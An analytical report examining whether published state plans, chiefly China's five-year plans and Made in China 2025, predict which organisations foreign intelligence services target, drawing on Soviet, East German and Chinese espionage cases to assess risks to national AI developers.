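# Do published state priorities predict which national AI developers will be spied on?

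## What is being predicted, and from which documents?

Economic espionage is the theft of commercial or technical secrets for the benefit of a foreign state or its companies. Several of the governments most often accused of it publicly announce what they want their industries and armed forces to be able to make. China's government sets out its economic and technological goals every five years. North Korea's leader lists the weapons he wants at party congresses, and Russia has a policy of replacing imports with domestic goods. For more than a decade, defenders have read such documents, especially China's, as forecasts of whom hackers will target next.

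The strongest form of the claim appeared on 31 March 2026 in The Strategist, the journal of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra. *Wondering where China's cyber effort will go next?* (2026) argues that analysts usually start from incidents and should start from intent. A five-year plan shows where Beijing means to concentrate effort, where it wants to depend less on foreigners and which gaps it hopes to close. The current plan repeatedly mentions semiconductors, advanced manufacturing, industrial software and the infrastructure behind AI, all fields where export controls and reliance on foreign suppliers hold China back. Stolen designs and process data would help it catch up sooner, so cyber espionage should increase in those fields. As precedent, the article cites the 13th plan (2016 to 2020), which promoted 5G mobile networks. State-aligned groups then targeted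 telecoms providers around the world for technical data on 5G equipment. The approach appeals to defenders because the plan is free to read and comes out before the break-in, and acting on it takes no new legal powers.

Shortly before China's 13th five-year plan came out, Adam Meyers of the security firm CrowdStrike was already calling its predecessor "effectively a road-map of everything China was going to target", in CIO's *China's next five-year plan offers preview of cybersecurity targets*. Under the new plan, he expected interest in clean energy, high-speed rail, electric cars, chips, farm technology and the logistics of ride-hailing apps. Two years later, in *China’s Non-Traditional Espionage Against the United States*, the senior US prosecutor Demers (2018) told the Senate that China's best-known industrial plan was "as much roadmap to theft as it is guidance to innovate".

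### Sectors, organisations, dates

People who say that the plan predicts the hacking may mean that it predicts which sectors will be hacked, which organisations within them, or when. Some of these are much harder to predict than others.

A sector forecast is the easiest to satisfy because sectors are so broad. In 2013 the US security firm Mandiant tied a hacking group it called APT1 to a unit of the Chinese army, partly because the group had hit at least four of the seven "strategic emerging industries" in China's 12th five-year plan. Mandiant used the plan for attribution, the judgement that a particular state or group carried out an intrusion, whereas a forecaster would use it to predict targets. In *Mandiant's APT1 "Mission" problem* (2013), the security writer Jeffrey Carr objected that five-year plans are very general, and that an attack on an energy company does not point to China merely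 because energy is in China's plan. France, Germany and Russia also spend on energy research, and Carr counted all three among the states that practise industrial espionage.

A sector label can also cover more or less depending on its English wording. Demers listed "biotechnology" as one of the ten sectors of Made in China 2025 and counted stolen corn seeds among the thefts that matched the plan. Other English versions call this sector "biopharma and high-performance medical devices", which does not fit corn seeds well.

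Forecasting which organisation will be targeted is much more useful to a defender, but industrial plans do not usually name foreign targets. Sometimes, though, so few companies make a technology that naming it identifies the likely targets. Demers told the senators that in 2016 China's central government publicly made DRAM, a basic kind of computer memory, a national priority and set up a company to mass-produce it. Only a handful of firms anywhere could make DRAM, and Micron, of Idaho, held 20 to 25 per cent of the market. According to a US indictment, a Taiwanese competitor then hired away three Micron employees, who took trade secrets worth up to $8.75 billion, and partnered with a Chinese state-owned manufacturer. Anyone who read the 2016 announcement could have put Micron on a short list of likely victims, but a priority such as "new materials" is too broad to produce such a list.

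The plans are least useful for predicting when a theft will happen. China has had a five-year plan in force almost without a break since 1953, so every theft follows some plan. A plan can help predict timing only if targeting shifts after a new item appears in it. Even then, getting from first approach to successful theft can take years, according to *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* (Lyons, 2026). Lyons is a former CIA officer who now helps American companies defend themselves against espionage. One of his cases shows how easy it is to get the order of events wrong. The Chinese turbine maker Sinovel obtained the control software of its supplier, American Superconductor, in 2011. Wind power is in Made in China 2025, but the State Council issued that plan four years after the theft. The 12th five-year plan is a better candidate because it listed "new energy", but it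 began in the same year as the theft and so gave little warning.

### Orders and opportunities

A published plan is a public government document naming the industries, technologies or weapons a state intends to develop. A heading such as "next-generation information technology" gives an intelligence officer little to act on. The officer works from a collection requirement, an instruction, usually secret, that tells an intelligence service what information or equipment to obtain. A US military *Glossary* defines collection management as the work of turning broad intelligence needs into collection requirements and tasking agencies with them. The forecast from published plans depends on some part of the public document, or the need behind it, becoming a collection requirement, and outsiders seldom see that step.

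A priority target is an organisation that a state singles out because it holds something the state has decided it needs. If an attempt fails, the state will try again. An opportunistic target is an organisation that intruders broke into because it was easy to reach or its data might sell, without prior instructions naming it or its technology. Carr suspected that much of the hacking Mandiant blamed on the Chinese army was opportunistic, done by professional hackers who took whatever looked valuable and found a buyer afterwards.

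Since the instruction is secret, an outsider has to judge by conduct. In *Common cyber attacks* (2016), the British government's NCSC tells companies that un-targeted attackers hit as many machines as possible, whoever owns them, while targeted attackers have a specific interest in the victim, or a client who does, and may spend months preparing before they tailor the attack to the victim's systems and staff. This distinction and the definition of a priority target give three signs to look for: repeated attempts after failure, approaches tailored to named members of staff, and theft of specific technical files rather than whatever is at hand.

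Two cases that Demers described show the second and third signs. US prosecutors charged Xu Yanjun, an officer in the Jiangsu branch of China's Ministry of State Security, with luring aviation experts from leading engine and aircraft companies to China. The experts believed they were giving university talks, but their audience worked for the Chinese government. In the other case, officers of the same branch allegedly ran a team of hackers against at least a dozen companies, several of which had data on one turbofan engine for airliners. A Chinese state-owned company was trying to build a comparable engine at the time. The officers also recruited at least two employees of one victim, who infected its network and warned their handlers when the police seemed to be closing in. Such effort suggests that the officers weren't taking data just because it might sell.

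These signs are good evidence of a priority target when they occur together, but each has a weakness. Criminals send tailored emails to named finance staff every day, so a personal approach alone proves little. Persistence is visible only if the victim records failed attempts and tells someone about them, and Lyons says that companies never report most economic espionage because they fear Chinese retaliation or their own shareholders. The tools don't show whether a target is a priority either. NCSC points out that skilled and unskilled attackers alike usually try off-the-shelf tools first, so attackers may use crude malware even on a priority target.

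### The Chinese documents

Made in China 2025 is the plan Western officials quote most. It dates from 8 May 2015, and its authors were frank about the problem. Chinese manufacturing was "large but not strong", wrote China's State Council in *Made in China 2025* (2015), and for core technologies and high-end equipment it depended heavily on foreign countries. The ten sectors chosen for support were:

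- next-generation information technology, including chips and software
- high-end computer-controlled machine tools and robotics
- aviation and space equipment
- offshore engineering equipment and high-tech ships
- advanced rail equipment
- energy-saving and new energy vehicles
- electrical equipment, including solar and wind power
- agricultural machinery
- new materials
- biopharma and high-performance medical devices

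That list covers a large part of modern industry. The more useful detail is in a technical roadmap that the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2015) posted that October, which English-speaking analysts call the Green Book. In its report *Made in China 2025* (2025), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, counts over 250 targets in the roadmap. For example, domestic firms were to supply half of China's semiconductors by 2020 and, by 2025, 80% of the ball screws, guide rails and spindles that move the parts of a machine tool. Beijing calls the Green Book non-binding, but outside analysts mostly treat it as semi-official.

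Targets of that kind let analysts look for capability gaps, meaning things a state has declared it needs but cannot yet make or freely buy. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, China reached 16.6 per cent self-sufficiency in chips in 2020, and foreign firms still hold 90 per cent of its market for high-end ball screws. The Commission judged that China had broadly met its goals in half the sectors and had fallen short mainly where a few foreign incumbents control specialised know-how. Whether a gap has closed is partly a matter of opinion. The Commission counted biopharma and medical devices among the successes, but *Made in China 2025*, a commentary by Mischer for the German research institute MERICS, rated the same sector a moderate success that still relies on foreign suppliers for its most advanced products.

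FRONTLINE's *Made in China 2025* (2019) recounts that within weeks of President Trump's first tariff announcement in June 2018, Chinese officials began to play the plan down and the authorities barred the country's media from reporting on it. That December the State Council left it off an updated list of priorities for local governments, which had included it in 2016, according to Caixin Global's *‘Made in China 2025’ Dropped From List of Local Government Priorities* (2018). MERICS's *Evolving Made in China 2025* notes that officials also largely dropped the phrase "self sufficiency rate" from policy papers, because foreigners took it as a sign that China meant to replace their products. Funding continued, however, and Mischer argues that a plan first meant to keep China from stalling at middle income grew, after the American restrictions on Huawei and ZTE, into a drive for self-reliance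 well beyond the ten sectors. The episode is a problem for forecasts based on published plans, because a government that sees foreigners reading its plan as a list of targets can publish less.

The aims themselves appear in China's five-year plans. Fortune (2016) reported the technologies in the draft of the 13th plan, Data Center Dynamics' *China's 14th Five Year Plan and what it means for data centers* picked out those in the 14th, and EUCLERA has translated the 15th.

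| Plan | Years | Technologies and industries named (a selection) | As given by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12th | 2011–2015 | Energy conservation; new-generation IT; biology; high-end equipment; new energy; new materials; new-energy cars | Carr |
| 13th | 2016–2020 | Semiconductors and chip materials; robotics; aviation equipment; satellites | Fortune |
| 14th | 2021–2025 | Quantum computing; semiconductors; agriculture; health and biology; deep sea and space; cloud computing; AI | Data Center Dynamics |
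| 15th | 2026–2030 | Next-generation IT; new energy; new materials; connected new-energy vehicles; robotics; biopharmaceuticals; high-end equipment; aerospace; also quantum technology, fusion, 6G and AI-driven robots | EUCLERA |

Five of the eight "strategic emerging industries" in the 15th plan were already in the 12th under nearly the same names, and biopharmaceuticals could loosely count as a sixth. These headings have barely changed in fifteen years, so a defender can't learn much from them about what is new. They also leave little out. According to SESEC's *China Charts 15th Five-Year Plan, Prioritizing Tech, Green Growth, and Opening Up*, the outline of the 15th plan, released on 13 March 2026, has 62 chapters and 171 sections, and it covers elderly care as well as chips.

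As with Made in China 2025, the specific technologies sought appear further down. Boxes in EUCLERA's text list high-speed precision bearings, domestic operating systems and databases, gallium oxide semiconductors and the CJ-1000A aircraft engine. They also list high-precision ball screws, a decade after the Green Book set its target for them. Subsidiary plans add more. China's State Council's *National 13th Five-Year Plan for the Development of Strategic Emerging Industries* (2016) sets numerical goals for many technologies, and its appendix assigns each type to particular ministries. Demers counted more than 100 such plans in a decade. They provide a lot of evidence but can also mislead, because an analyst who starts from a theft and then searches a hundred plans will probably find the stolen technology in one of them.

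### North Korea and Russia

North Korea's announcements are narrower, and such a short list gives an analyst fewer chances of a lucky match. According to Gulf Times' *North Korea’s new Congress to reset weapons development goals*, Kim Jong Un's report to the 2021 party congress called for hypersonic weapons and a solid-fuel intercontinental missile, among other systems, and analysts thought he had achieved only part of the list by the next congress, in February 2026. The goals set at the 2026 congress include land- and sea-based missile complexes, AI-powered attack drones and reconnaissance satellites, according to NK Insider's *Party Congress reaffirms rejection of reunification, South Korea is now an “enemy”*.

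For Russia, the evidence comes from both the government's import-substitution policy, which shows what it hopes to make at home, and its opponents' sanctions lists, which show what they are trying to deny it. But Russia can still buy some sanctioned goods from China, which gives it less reason to steal them. European makers of machine tools largely stopped supplying Russia in 2022, and China took their place. US officials found that China also supplied 90 per cent of the chips that Russia's arms industry imported in 2023, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission.

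### What an AI developer has to lose

A national AI developer is a laboratory or company that a government funds, owns or has chosen to build AI models for the country. This report covers developers in middle powers, which are states with substantial technical and economic strength other than the United States and China, such as France, South Korea, Canada or the United Arab Emirates. The most obvious thing to steal from these developers is a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, because anyone who has them can run it. Some developers publish their weights, so nobody needs to steal them, but these developers may still keep their training methods and data secret. A few also have chip designs.

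Staff hold much of the rest in their heads or on their laptops. A US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, on fourteen counts of economic espionage and trade secret theft for taking over two thousand pages of secrets, including designs for the company's AI chips. Ding pitched the designs openly to investors in China, and Lyons thinks that state plans such as Made in China 2025 help make such theft profitable. If so, a plan can steer a thief who received no orders, and the victim would count as an opportunistic target even though the thief chose the files carefully. Tromblay (2025), in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, considers insiders the most damaging route for Chinese economic espionage in general.

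A rival can also take some of a model's value without breaking in or recruiting anyone, through distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. It can collect those outputs through ordinary user accounts. In April 2026 the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" theft of American AI technology through tens of thousands of proxy accounts, according to Legis1, a service that covers Congress.

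The NCSC advises that every organisation connected to the internet should expect un-targeted attacks and put basic controls in place. An organisation that may be singled out needs a deeper and more expensive defence. A ministry in a middle power, with a limited security budget, can pay for that defence in only a few places. Its AI developer has to compete for the money with chip plants, telecoms operators, defence firms and university laboratories, most of them in sectors that China's plans also name. A forecast by sector would include all of them. To choose between them, the ministry would need to know which organisation a foreign service has been told to get into and roughly how soon, because a model's weights may be out of date in a year, unlike an engine design.

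## How does a state's need become an order to steal?

The Soviet Union of the 1970s and early 1980s is the best-documented example of a state turning its needs into orders for its spies. The Military Industrial Commission, or VPK from its Russian initials, brought together the heads of the main arms-making ministries. It coordinated the development of all Soviet weapons and ran a national programme for acquiring Western technology. Most of the detail comes from *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1985), a white paper that the Pentagon released in September of that year. The paper carries no agency's name, but Gates (1985), then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, told recipients in *LETTER TO (SANITIZED) FROM ROBERT M. GATES* that they might find its graphics and style familiar. American officials wanted companies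 and allies to guard their technology more closely, so they had a motive to make the Soviet programme look formidable. Still, the sample orders in the paper are specific enough to show how the system worked.

### One request through the Soviet system

In the late 1970s Soviet engineers were developing long-range cruise missiles. These missiles need a large onboard digital memory to navigate, and Soviet industry had a history of trouble with computers of that kind. The engineers would have known where they lagged, because Soviet standards required them to compare their hardware with foreign counterparts at different stages of design. Design bureaus requested the Western documents and equipment they wanted, and the VPK turned the requests from twelve industries into lists of collection requirements. The paper Gates sent out reproduces three entries from those lists.

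| Period | Ministries asking | What they wanted | Grade | Maximum budget | Who was to get it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | Radio industry | Technical documents on three IBM 370 computers, dated 1974 or later; news of IBM's projects | Not shown | Not shown | KGB |
| Late 1970s | Aviation; communications equipment; electronics | Components and programming devices for a cruise missile's digital memory; samples and documents | A-I, "most critical" | 170,000 roubles | KGB |
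| Early 1980s | Electronics | A Xincom tester for semiconductor memory; sample and documents | B-I | 4,500,000 roubles | Ministry of Foreign Trade and KGB |

The VPK gave the grade A-I to technology that might solve a problem in producing a future weapon, and B-I to technology that would save a lot of time and money in producing new weapons. The requirement data also listed the firms that had the item and sometimes the people there who held it.

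The order for the missile memory went to the KGB, whose scientific arm, Directorate T, had about 1,000 officers. Nearly 300 of them worked abroad, and most of those were trained scientists with cover jobs such as science attaché or trade official. The VPK also gave requirements to the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. For several arms ministries, the GRU probably met two to ten times as many requirements as the KGB did. The Office of the Secretary of Defense thought this was partly because GRU officers understood more clearly what they were supposed to collect.

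Everything the collectors brought home went through the State Committee for Science and Technology, the central clearing house, which also monitored how well industry absorbed it. The ministries assessed the results, and once a year the VPK reported to the head of government and the party's Central Committee on how many requirements its collectors had met and how much money that had saved. The collectors' headquarters received copies. In one success, Soviet engineers copied the design of the Xincom tester and, according to the white paper, saved several hundred man-years of work.

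In the early 1980s the VPK issued more than 3,500 requirements a year. It kept about half a billion roubles available each year to pay for them (roughly $1.4 billion in 1980 purchasing power), an average of about 140,000 roubles each. The money set aside for an item was a poor guide to its priority. The missile memory had a fairly ordinary budget despite its top grade, while the tester had about thirty times the average, presumably because the electronics ministry also wanted to buy it in quantity for its production lines.

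In any one year the collectors met about a third of the requirements, fully or in part. The other two-thirds remained targets, so in this case the state's own records show that it kept trying after a failure. *The Farewell Dossier*, a memoir by Weiss, the former White House official who worked on the problem, gives a much higher success rate of two-thirds to three-quarters for Line X, the operating arm of Directorate T. The two figures need not conflict, because Weiss was describing one service's results since 1970. Collectors who met a third of their outstanding requirements every year would have met about 70 per cent of a given list after three years.

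### What an outsider could have guessed

VPK entries were far more detailed than any published plan. China's Green Book sets target market shares for ball screws, whereas a VPK entry could give the American company, the model number and the person to approach. The VPK issued more general guidance first, but even that concerned a particular American system, such as the space shuttle, or technology, such as that used to guide the Maverick missile. Funded requirements followed, with more than 1.25 million roubles allocated for a Mark 46 torpedo and more than 50,000 for a radio from the U-2 spy plane.

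Someone without access to the lists could still have guessed part of their contents from where Soviet technology lagged. About half of the requirements that collectors met between 1976 and 1980 were for electronics and communications equipment, and Soviet electronics was more than a decade behind the West, according to Weiss. However, the armour and electro-optics industry saved the most money by using Western technology, almost a fifth of the total. The Soviet Union already equalled or led the West in armour, and its designers used foreign technology to improve it further, so an analyst looking for capability gaps would probably have overlooked tanks.

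A public list of the largest US defence contractors would have predicted fairly well which companies the Soviets wanted technology from. The Office of the Secretary of Defense ranked the hundred largest contractors of 1983 by how often the Soviets had identified them as sources of technology they needed. Eight of the ten most frequently named were among the fourteen largest contractors. The other two were Allied and Du Pont, the chemical company, which was only 80th by value of contracts. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology was 71st by contracts but 13th in Soviet interest, while Tenneco was 8th by contracts but 31st in Soviet interest. The comparison overstates how well size predicts Soviet interest, because it excluded companies outside the top hundred, however much the VPK wanted their products.

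In the early 1970s, Weiss and a few colleagues tried to forecast Soviet theft from Soviet need. They reasoned that the Soviet Union was behind in important technologies, had skilled spies, and had gained easier access to American firms as relations improved. The officials in charge of US intelligence requirements replied that there was no evidence. Proof came in 1981, when President Mitterrand told President Reagan that French intelligence had a source inside Directorate T, Colonel Vladimir Vetrov. Vetrov had photographed about 4,000 KGB documents, including reports on which objectives the directorate had yet to meet.

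The forecast had been right but too general to be much use. With Vetrov's list, the CIA could doctor goods to match outstanding requirements and let Line X obtain them. Weiss recalls faulty computer chips that ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines on a gas pipeline and defective plans that disrupted chemical plants. He calls the scheme a great success, though he proposed it himself and is hardly neutral. But the CIA couldn't have attempted it knowing only that the Soviet Union needed computers.

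The same memoir shows how an export ban can turn a need into an order. In March 1974 President Nixon approved rules that kept the most powerful American computers out of communist countries. Soviet engineers would have to design their own, and Line X would have to steal what they could not work out. The IBM entry in the table comes from the same years. The Soviets later copied the architecture of IBM's 360 and 370 machines for their own Ryad series.

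Theft sometimes came before the need. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, Western documents prompted several hundred new Soviet military research projects each year on subjects that had not been under consideration. Papers on the radars of the American F-14 and F-18 fighters, for example, led to two long-term projects to design a new air-to-air missile system. If stolen documents can add items to a state's research programme, a match between the programme and the state's thefts does not prove that the programme came first.

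A VPK requirement was an order to obtain something, but collectors did not necessarily have to steal it. About 90 per cent of the roughly 100,000 documents they acquired each year were unclassified. In aerospace, the most important unclassified source was NASA and its contractors. The VPK identified at least 35 scientific conferences in advance as likely places to find what it required, and the number of American universities it named as sources rose from about 20 to more than 60. Secret methods were more important for the most valuable items. The Soviet intelligence services and their East European allies met about 90 per cent of the requirements that Moscow judged most significant, and about 70 per cent of the most significant material was probably classified, embargoed or under some other Western control. Someone who knew exactly what a state wanted would therefore still predict too many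 thefts, because the state can get much of it through publications, purchases or visits.

### What East Germany's archive adds

East Germany's foreign intelligence service, part of the Stasi, had its own branch for science and technology, with about 260 full-time staff by the end of 1988. One of the branch's three collection departments was responsible for machine building and "embargo goods", which the West refused to sell. The record of what the Stasi received survived the regime's collapse by luck. The working-paper version of *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) describes a database of 189,725 pieces of information received between 1970 and 1989, each with a date, a code name for the source and keywords. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to assign each item to an industry. They then tested whether industries that received more of this information caught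 up faster with their West German counterparts in total factor productivity, which measures output from a given amount of labour and capital.

Espionage helped East German industries catch up with their West German counterparts. The published version of *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) estimates that without it, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. Relatively few high-quality items produced most of the benefit, and the gains were largest in industries that were already close to the West German level. This complicates the search for capability gaps, because a government that wants the best return on its spies might send them to industries that have nearly caught up, even though its plans focus most on the weaknesses of those furthest behind. However, the estimate measures what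 the information was worth, which a spy agency may not know when it gives out its orders.

The study measures deliveries, so it can't separate items East German industry had requested from items an informant happened to have within reach. The Stasi's informants were often mid-level company engineers, and they passed on what their jobs gave them access to. One worked for the arms maker MBB and another for Texas Instruments.

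To check that the information caused the catching up, Glitz and Meyersson ran one test using only information from informants who had been active since the start of the period. In another, they looked at what happened when informants suddenly stopped reporting. Both tests required the flow of secrets from an industry to depend partly on which informants were already in place, regardless of what East Germany needed that year. Both tests worked, and they gave somewhat larger effects than the main estimate. A defender trying to forecast theft from the Stasi's orders alone would therefore have missed some of it.

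### China's open requests

Much less is known about China's secret requirements, but China also gathers technology through an open channel that leaves a public record. The Ministry of Science and Technology has more than 140 science and technology diplomats in embassies and consulates in at least 52 countries. Their official duties include carrying out Made in China 2025, so in this channel a published plan is known to become an instruction. *China's Foreign Technology Wish List* (Fedasiuk, Weinstein and Puglisi, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, traced how the channel works.

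A Chinese company with a technical problem can fill in a form for the ministry. The company describes the technology and performance it needs, and ticks a box to show whether the need will last six months, a year or longer. It also indicates whether the foreign side faces export restrictions on the technology. It can name the foreign organisation it would like to work with, and must declare that it has disclosed no state secrets. The form resembles an entry on a VPK list in that it gives a requester, an item and a possible source, but it has no priority grade or budget.

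The diplomats then look for a match abroad, with help from Chinese professional associations and from the United Front, a network of organisations through which the Communist Party seeks influence overseas. The ministry publishes what they find in a monthly bulletin of "cooperation opportunities".

Fedasiuk and colleagues collected all 642 opportunities from the bulletins of 2015 to 2020. These involved 335 companies, universities, laboratories and individuals in 37 countries, most of the projects being in countries allied to the United States. The researchers sorted each project by hand into one of the ten sectors of Made in China 2025 or into "other":

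| Sector | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| Biopharmaceuticals and medical devices | 25% |
| Information technology | 17% |
| New materials | 12% |
| The seven remaining sectors together | About a third |
| Outside all ten | Nearly one in eight |

About a quarter of the projects were related to AI, according to a separate keyword count, and these could fall under any of the headings. Many projects outside the ten sectors were in fields the government also considers important, such as water and air purification.

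The shares are only approximate. Two of the researchers independently labelled the same 100 reports and chose the same label for 67 of them. If they had assigned labels at random in the proportions above, they would have agreed about one time in seven, so the labels are informative. But because they disagreed on a third of the reports, the order of the smaller sectors is uncertain. The largest share is also inconsistent with its project count. The study gives 190 biopharmaceutical projects as 25 per cent, but 190 out of 642 is 30 per cent.

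Seven in eight projects fell inside the plan, but its ten sectors are broad enough to include much of what any technology scout would notice. The diplomats also reported things that no reader of the plan would have predicted, including an automatic floor cleaner and a biodegradable coffee cup from Ireland. Some reports probably reflect what foreigners were offering more than what China needed. When the Houston consulate listed Carmell Therapeutics, for instance, the American company was looking for $20 million and a joint venture in China.

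The bulletins go back to 2008, so they could support a better test of the plan's influence. If the mix of technologies changed after Made in China 2025 came out in May 2015, that would suggest the plan altered what the diplomats looked for. Fedasiuk and colleagues coded only the bulletins from 2015 onwards, so their figures don't separate the plan's effect from interests China already had.

They did check what happened next to 30 companies, picked at random from the 2015 and 2016 reports. Fourteen made a deal with a Chinese firm or otherwise exposed their intellectual property, eight did not, and there was too little evidence to judge the other eight. Fourteen is a generous count of successes, because it includes a South Korean company that attended a conference in Chengdu, and Norway's Goodtech, which agreed to sell a business to a Chinese buyer five days before the embassy in Oslo filed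 its report.

The diplomats were openly looking for foreigners who would sell, license or cooperate, not stealing technology. A company that holds scarce technology and refuses to share it is less likely to appear in such a bulletin, but it may be more likely to be spied on if China needs the technology badly enough. A defender can use the bulletins to see in detail which products interested Chinese officials, but an organisation's absence from them does not mean it is safe.

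### Stealing to order and stealing to sell

Xu Yanjun, the Jiangsu state security officer who lured aviation experts to China with invitations to lecture, appeared to be acting on an order. US prosecutors said he had pursued leading aviation companies since at least December 2013. He wanted the secrets of GE Aviation's composite engine fan, which no competitor had been able to duplicate. In March 2017, a GE engineer in Ohio received an invitation to speak at a Chinese university. The engineer went, accepted travel expenses and a fee, and met Xu, who used a false name.

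The following January, Xu asked the engineer for specifications and information on the design process. GE was working with the FBI by then, and it approved the two-page document the engineer sent. Xu then asked for a directory of the files on the engineer's work computer and proposed a meeting in Europe. Belgian police arrested him when he arrived for the meeting in April 2018. A federal jury in Cincinnati convicted him in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2022.

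China wanted a domestic engine for the airliner it was developing. Very few companies make large airliner engines, and one of them, GE Aviation, had the fan. A careful reader of China's plans could therefore have put GE Aviation on a short list of likely targets, much as the 2016 announcement on memory chips pointed to Micron.

Xu started at least 17 months before Made in China 2025 appeared. The earlier 12th five-year plan had included "high-end equipment", which is too vague to direct an officer to engine fans. More likely, the need for an engine produced both the operation and the later plan. If so, Beijing's decision to stop talking about Made in China 2025 would not have ended an operation already under way. The need has also outlasted Xu's career. The CJ-1000A aircraft engine is still in the plan for 2026 to 2030, so makers of comparable engines have reason to expect further attempts.

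The leak from i-Soon suggests the opposite. I-Soon was a hacking contractor based in Shanghai, a private company that breaks into networks for state agencies or sells them what it has taken. In February 2024 an unknown person posted several hundred of its files on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and two employees confirmed the leak to the Associated Press. The files included contracts, sales material, staff chats and records of data taken abroad, including immigration data from India and call logs from a South Korean telecoms company.

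US prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers in March 2025. According to the indictment, the company sometimes hacked at the request of the Ministry of State Security or the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. At other times it hacked on its own initiative, then sold or tried to sell the stolen data to at least 43 bureaus of the two ministries. It charged roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox.

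When i-Soon broke into a network first and looked for a buyer later, there was no collection requirement for an outsider to predict. Its staff had to weigh how easily they could get in against what they thought a bureau would pay for the contents. The state's needs still had some influence through those guesses. If bureaus paid well for chip designs, contractors would look for them, and a published plan might help contractors guess what bureaus would buy. But many of i-Soon's customers were police and regional security offices that wanted to watch foreign governments, dissidents and ethnic minorities, and an industrial plan is little help in forecasting that demand.

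The leaked files come from one company, I-Soon, and whoever leaked them may have chosen which ones to release, so they can't show how much Chinese hacking works this way. Not all Chinese hackers work on speculation. The team that Jiangsu officers allegedly ran seems, like Xu, to have been after a particular product.

An intrusion by officers like Xu is evidence of what the state wanted, but an intrusion by a contractor may only be evidence of what the contractor hoped to sell, and the contractor may never have sold some of the data. Analysts who count every past victim as proof of state priorities will therefore overstate how much the state had planned. A bureau that buys a company's stolen emails and finds them useful may also order more. The next intrusion would then follow a state instruction, even if the company's field was never in a plan.

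## Have Chinese intrusions hit the sectors named in the plans?

Over the past two decades, Chinese hackers and spies have hit most of the sectors in China's industrial plans, and most sectors outside them as well. An analyst can measure the match as the share of a plan's sectors that contain a victim, or as the share of victims that belong to those sectors. Most published claims give the first figure, but the second is more useful to a defender. A group that broke into one company in every industry would hit every sector in the plan, but reading the plan would not have helped anyone guess which companies it would choose.

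### APT1 and the 12th five-year plan

The oldest well-known count is in Mandiant's *APT1*, the February 2013 report that tied a hacking group to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. Mandiant had traced the group to 141 victim organisations since 2006, 115 of them in the United States. It assigned each victim to one of 20 industries, using a business directory and, where it could, the content of the stolen files. On that basis, it found that the group had targeted at least four of the seven strategic emerging industries in China's 12th five-year plan.

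Mandiant did not say which four of the plan's seven industries it meant. Information technology and aerospace companies top its chart of victims, and they match the plan's "new-generation IT" and "high-end equipment" well enough. Energy companies also appear, but that category could include oil as well as the plan's "new energy". Public administration comes third. Law firms, financial, mining and media companies, and international organisations are further down, and none of them belong to the seven industries.

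Mandiant wrote that APT1 "does not target industries systematically" and more likely stole from an enormous range of them continuously. In January 2011 alone, the group broke into the networks of at least 17 new victims in ten industries.

The dates also weaken the match. The 12th plan began in 2011, but Mandiant's count includes victims from 2006 onwards. The plan can't have guided the earlier break-ins, although the same needs may have led to both the plan and the break-ins, as seems to have happened with GE's engine fan.

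APT1 took business communications as well as technology. In 2008 the group broke into a company in a wholesale industry, and over the next two and a half years it repeatedly read the email of the chief executive and the general counsel. In the same period, according to press reports, China negotiated a double-digit cut in the price of one of the company's major commodities. Mandiant acknowledged that this might be a coincidence. If it was not, the hackers were helping a Chinese buyer negotiate, and nobody could have predicted that victim from a list of emerging industries.

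### What the critics said about APT1

The Internet Governance Project, a group that studies internet policy, found the link to the plan absurd and called it a "spurious correlation". It argued that nothing would stop an army unit guided by the plan from hitting all seven industries, yet the victims came from only four of them and from many industries outside the plan. The group also doubted that Beijing could pass its goals down so precisely to a small unit choosing which networks to break into. It thought the hackers had more likely looked at any organisation that seemed interesting and taken whatever they could.

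The three missing industries are weak evidence against the idea that the plan served as a target list. Mandiant saw only some of APT1's victims, and it counted APT1 as one of more than 20 groups operating from China, so another group may have been responsible for those industries. The many victims outside the plan are stronger evidence against the idea.

Carr, the security writer who thought five-year plans too general to identify a culprit, made his case by listing what other governments wanted. His company, Taia Global, had compared the research priorities of 13 states. These are some of them:

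| Country | Research priorities |
|---|---|
| France | Energy; biotechnology; IT; space; transport |
| Russia | Energy; robotics; information and telecoms; nanotechnology; life sciences; environment |
| South Korea | Manufacturing; nanotechnology; semiconductors; transport; chemicals |
| Israel | Telecoms; medicine; chemistry; IT; biotechnology; nanotechnology |

A break-in at a biotechnology company would fit French, Israeli and Russian priorities about as well as Chinese ones. Carr still thought that studying a state's research priorities in enough detail could show a company which of its files were at risk. Taia Global was developing a product to do that, so he also had a commercial reason to find Mandiant's version of the method crude.

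Carr's objection does little to weaken the attribution itself, because Mandiant had much better evidence. It had watched the intruders log in to their attack machines 1,905 times. In more than 97 per cent of those sessions, they used internet addresses registered in Shanghai and computers set to simplified Chinese. One hacker received a verification code on a Shanghai mobile phone. Mandiant also found a memo in which managers at the state-owned China Telecom agreed to give Unit 61398 access to fibre-optic channels in the interests of national defence. The Internet Governance Project accepted that the break-ins came from the Pudong district of Shanghai, with at least the government's tacit approval, but reserved judgement on whether the army unit was responsible. In May 2014 US prosecutors charged five of the unit's officers.

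Mandiant's attribution would stand without the plan as evidence. MERICS's *Here to stay*, a November 2023 study of Chinese hacking, calls a match with a government's known goals the weakest basis for attribution and warns that it can skew the data. That skew is a serious problem when testing whether the plans predict targets. If investigators blame China for a break-in partly because a Chinese plan names the victim's industry, a later count of Chinese break-ins will match the plan partly because of how they chose the cases.

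### Criminal charges in eight of ten sectors

Adam Hickey, a senior US Justice Department official, said in an April 2019 speech (*Deputy Assistant Attorney General Adam S. Hickey of the National Security Division*) that since the release of Made in China 2025, the department had charged Chinese individuals and entities with trade secret theft in at least eight of the plan's ten sectors. This is the claim most often repeated about the plan.

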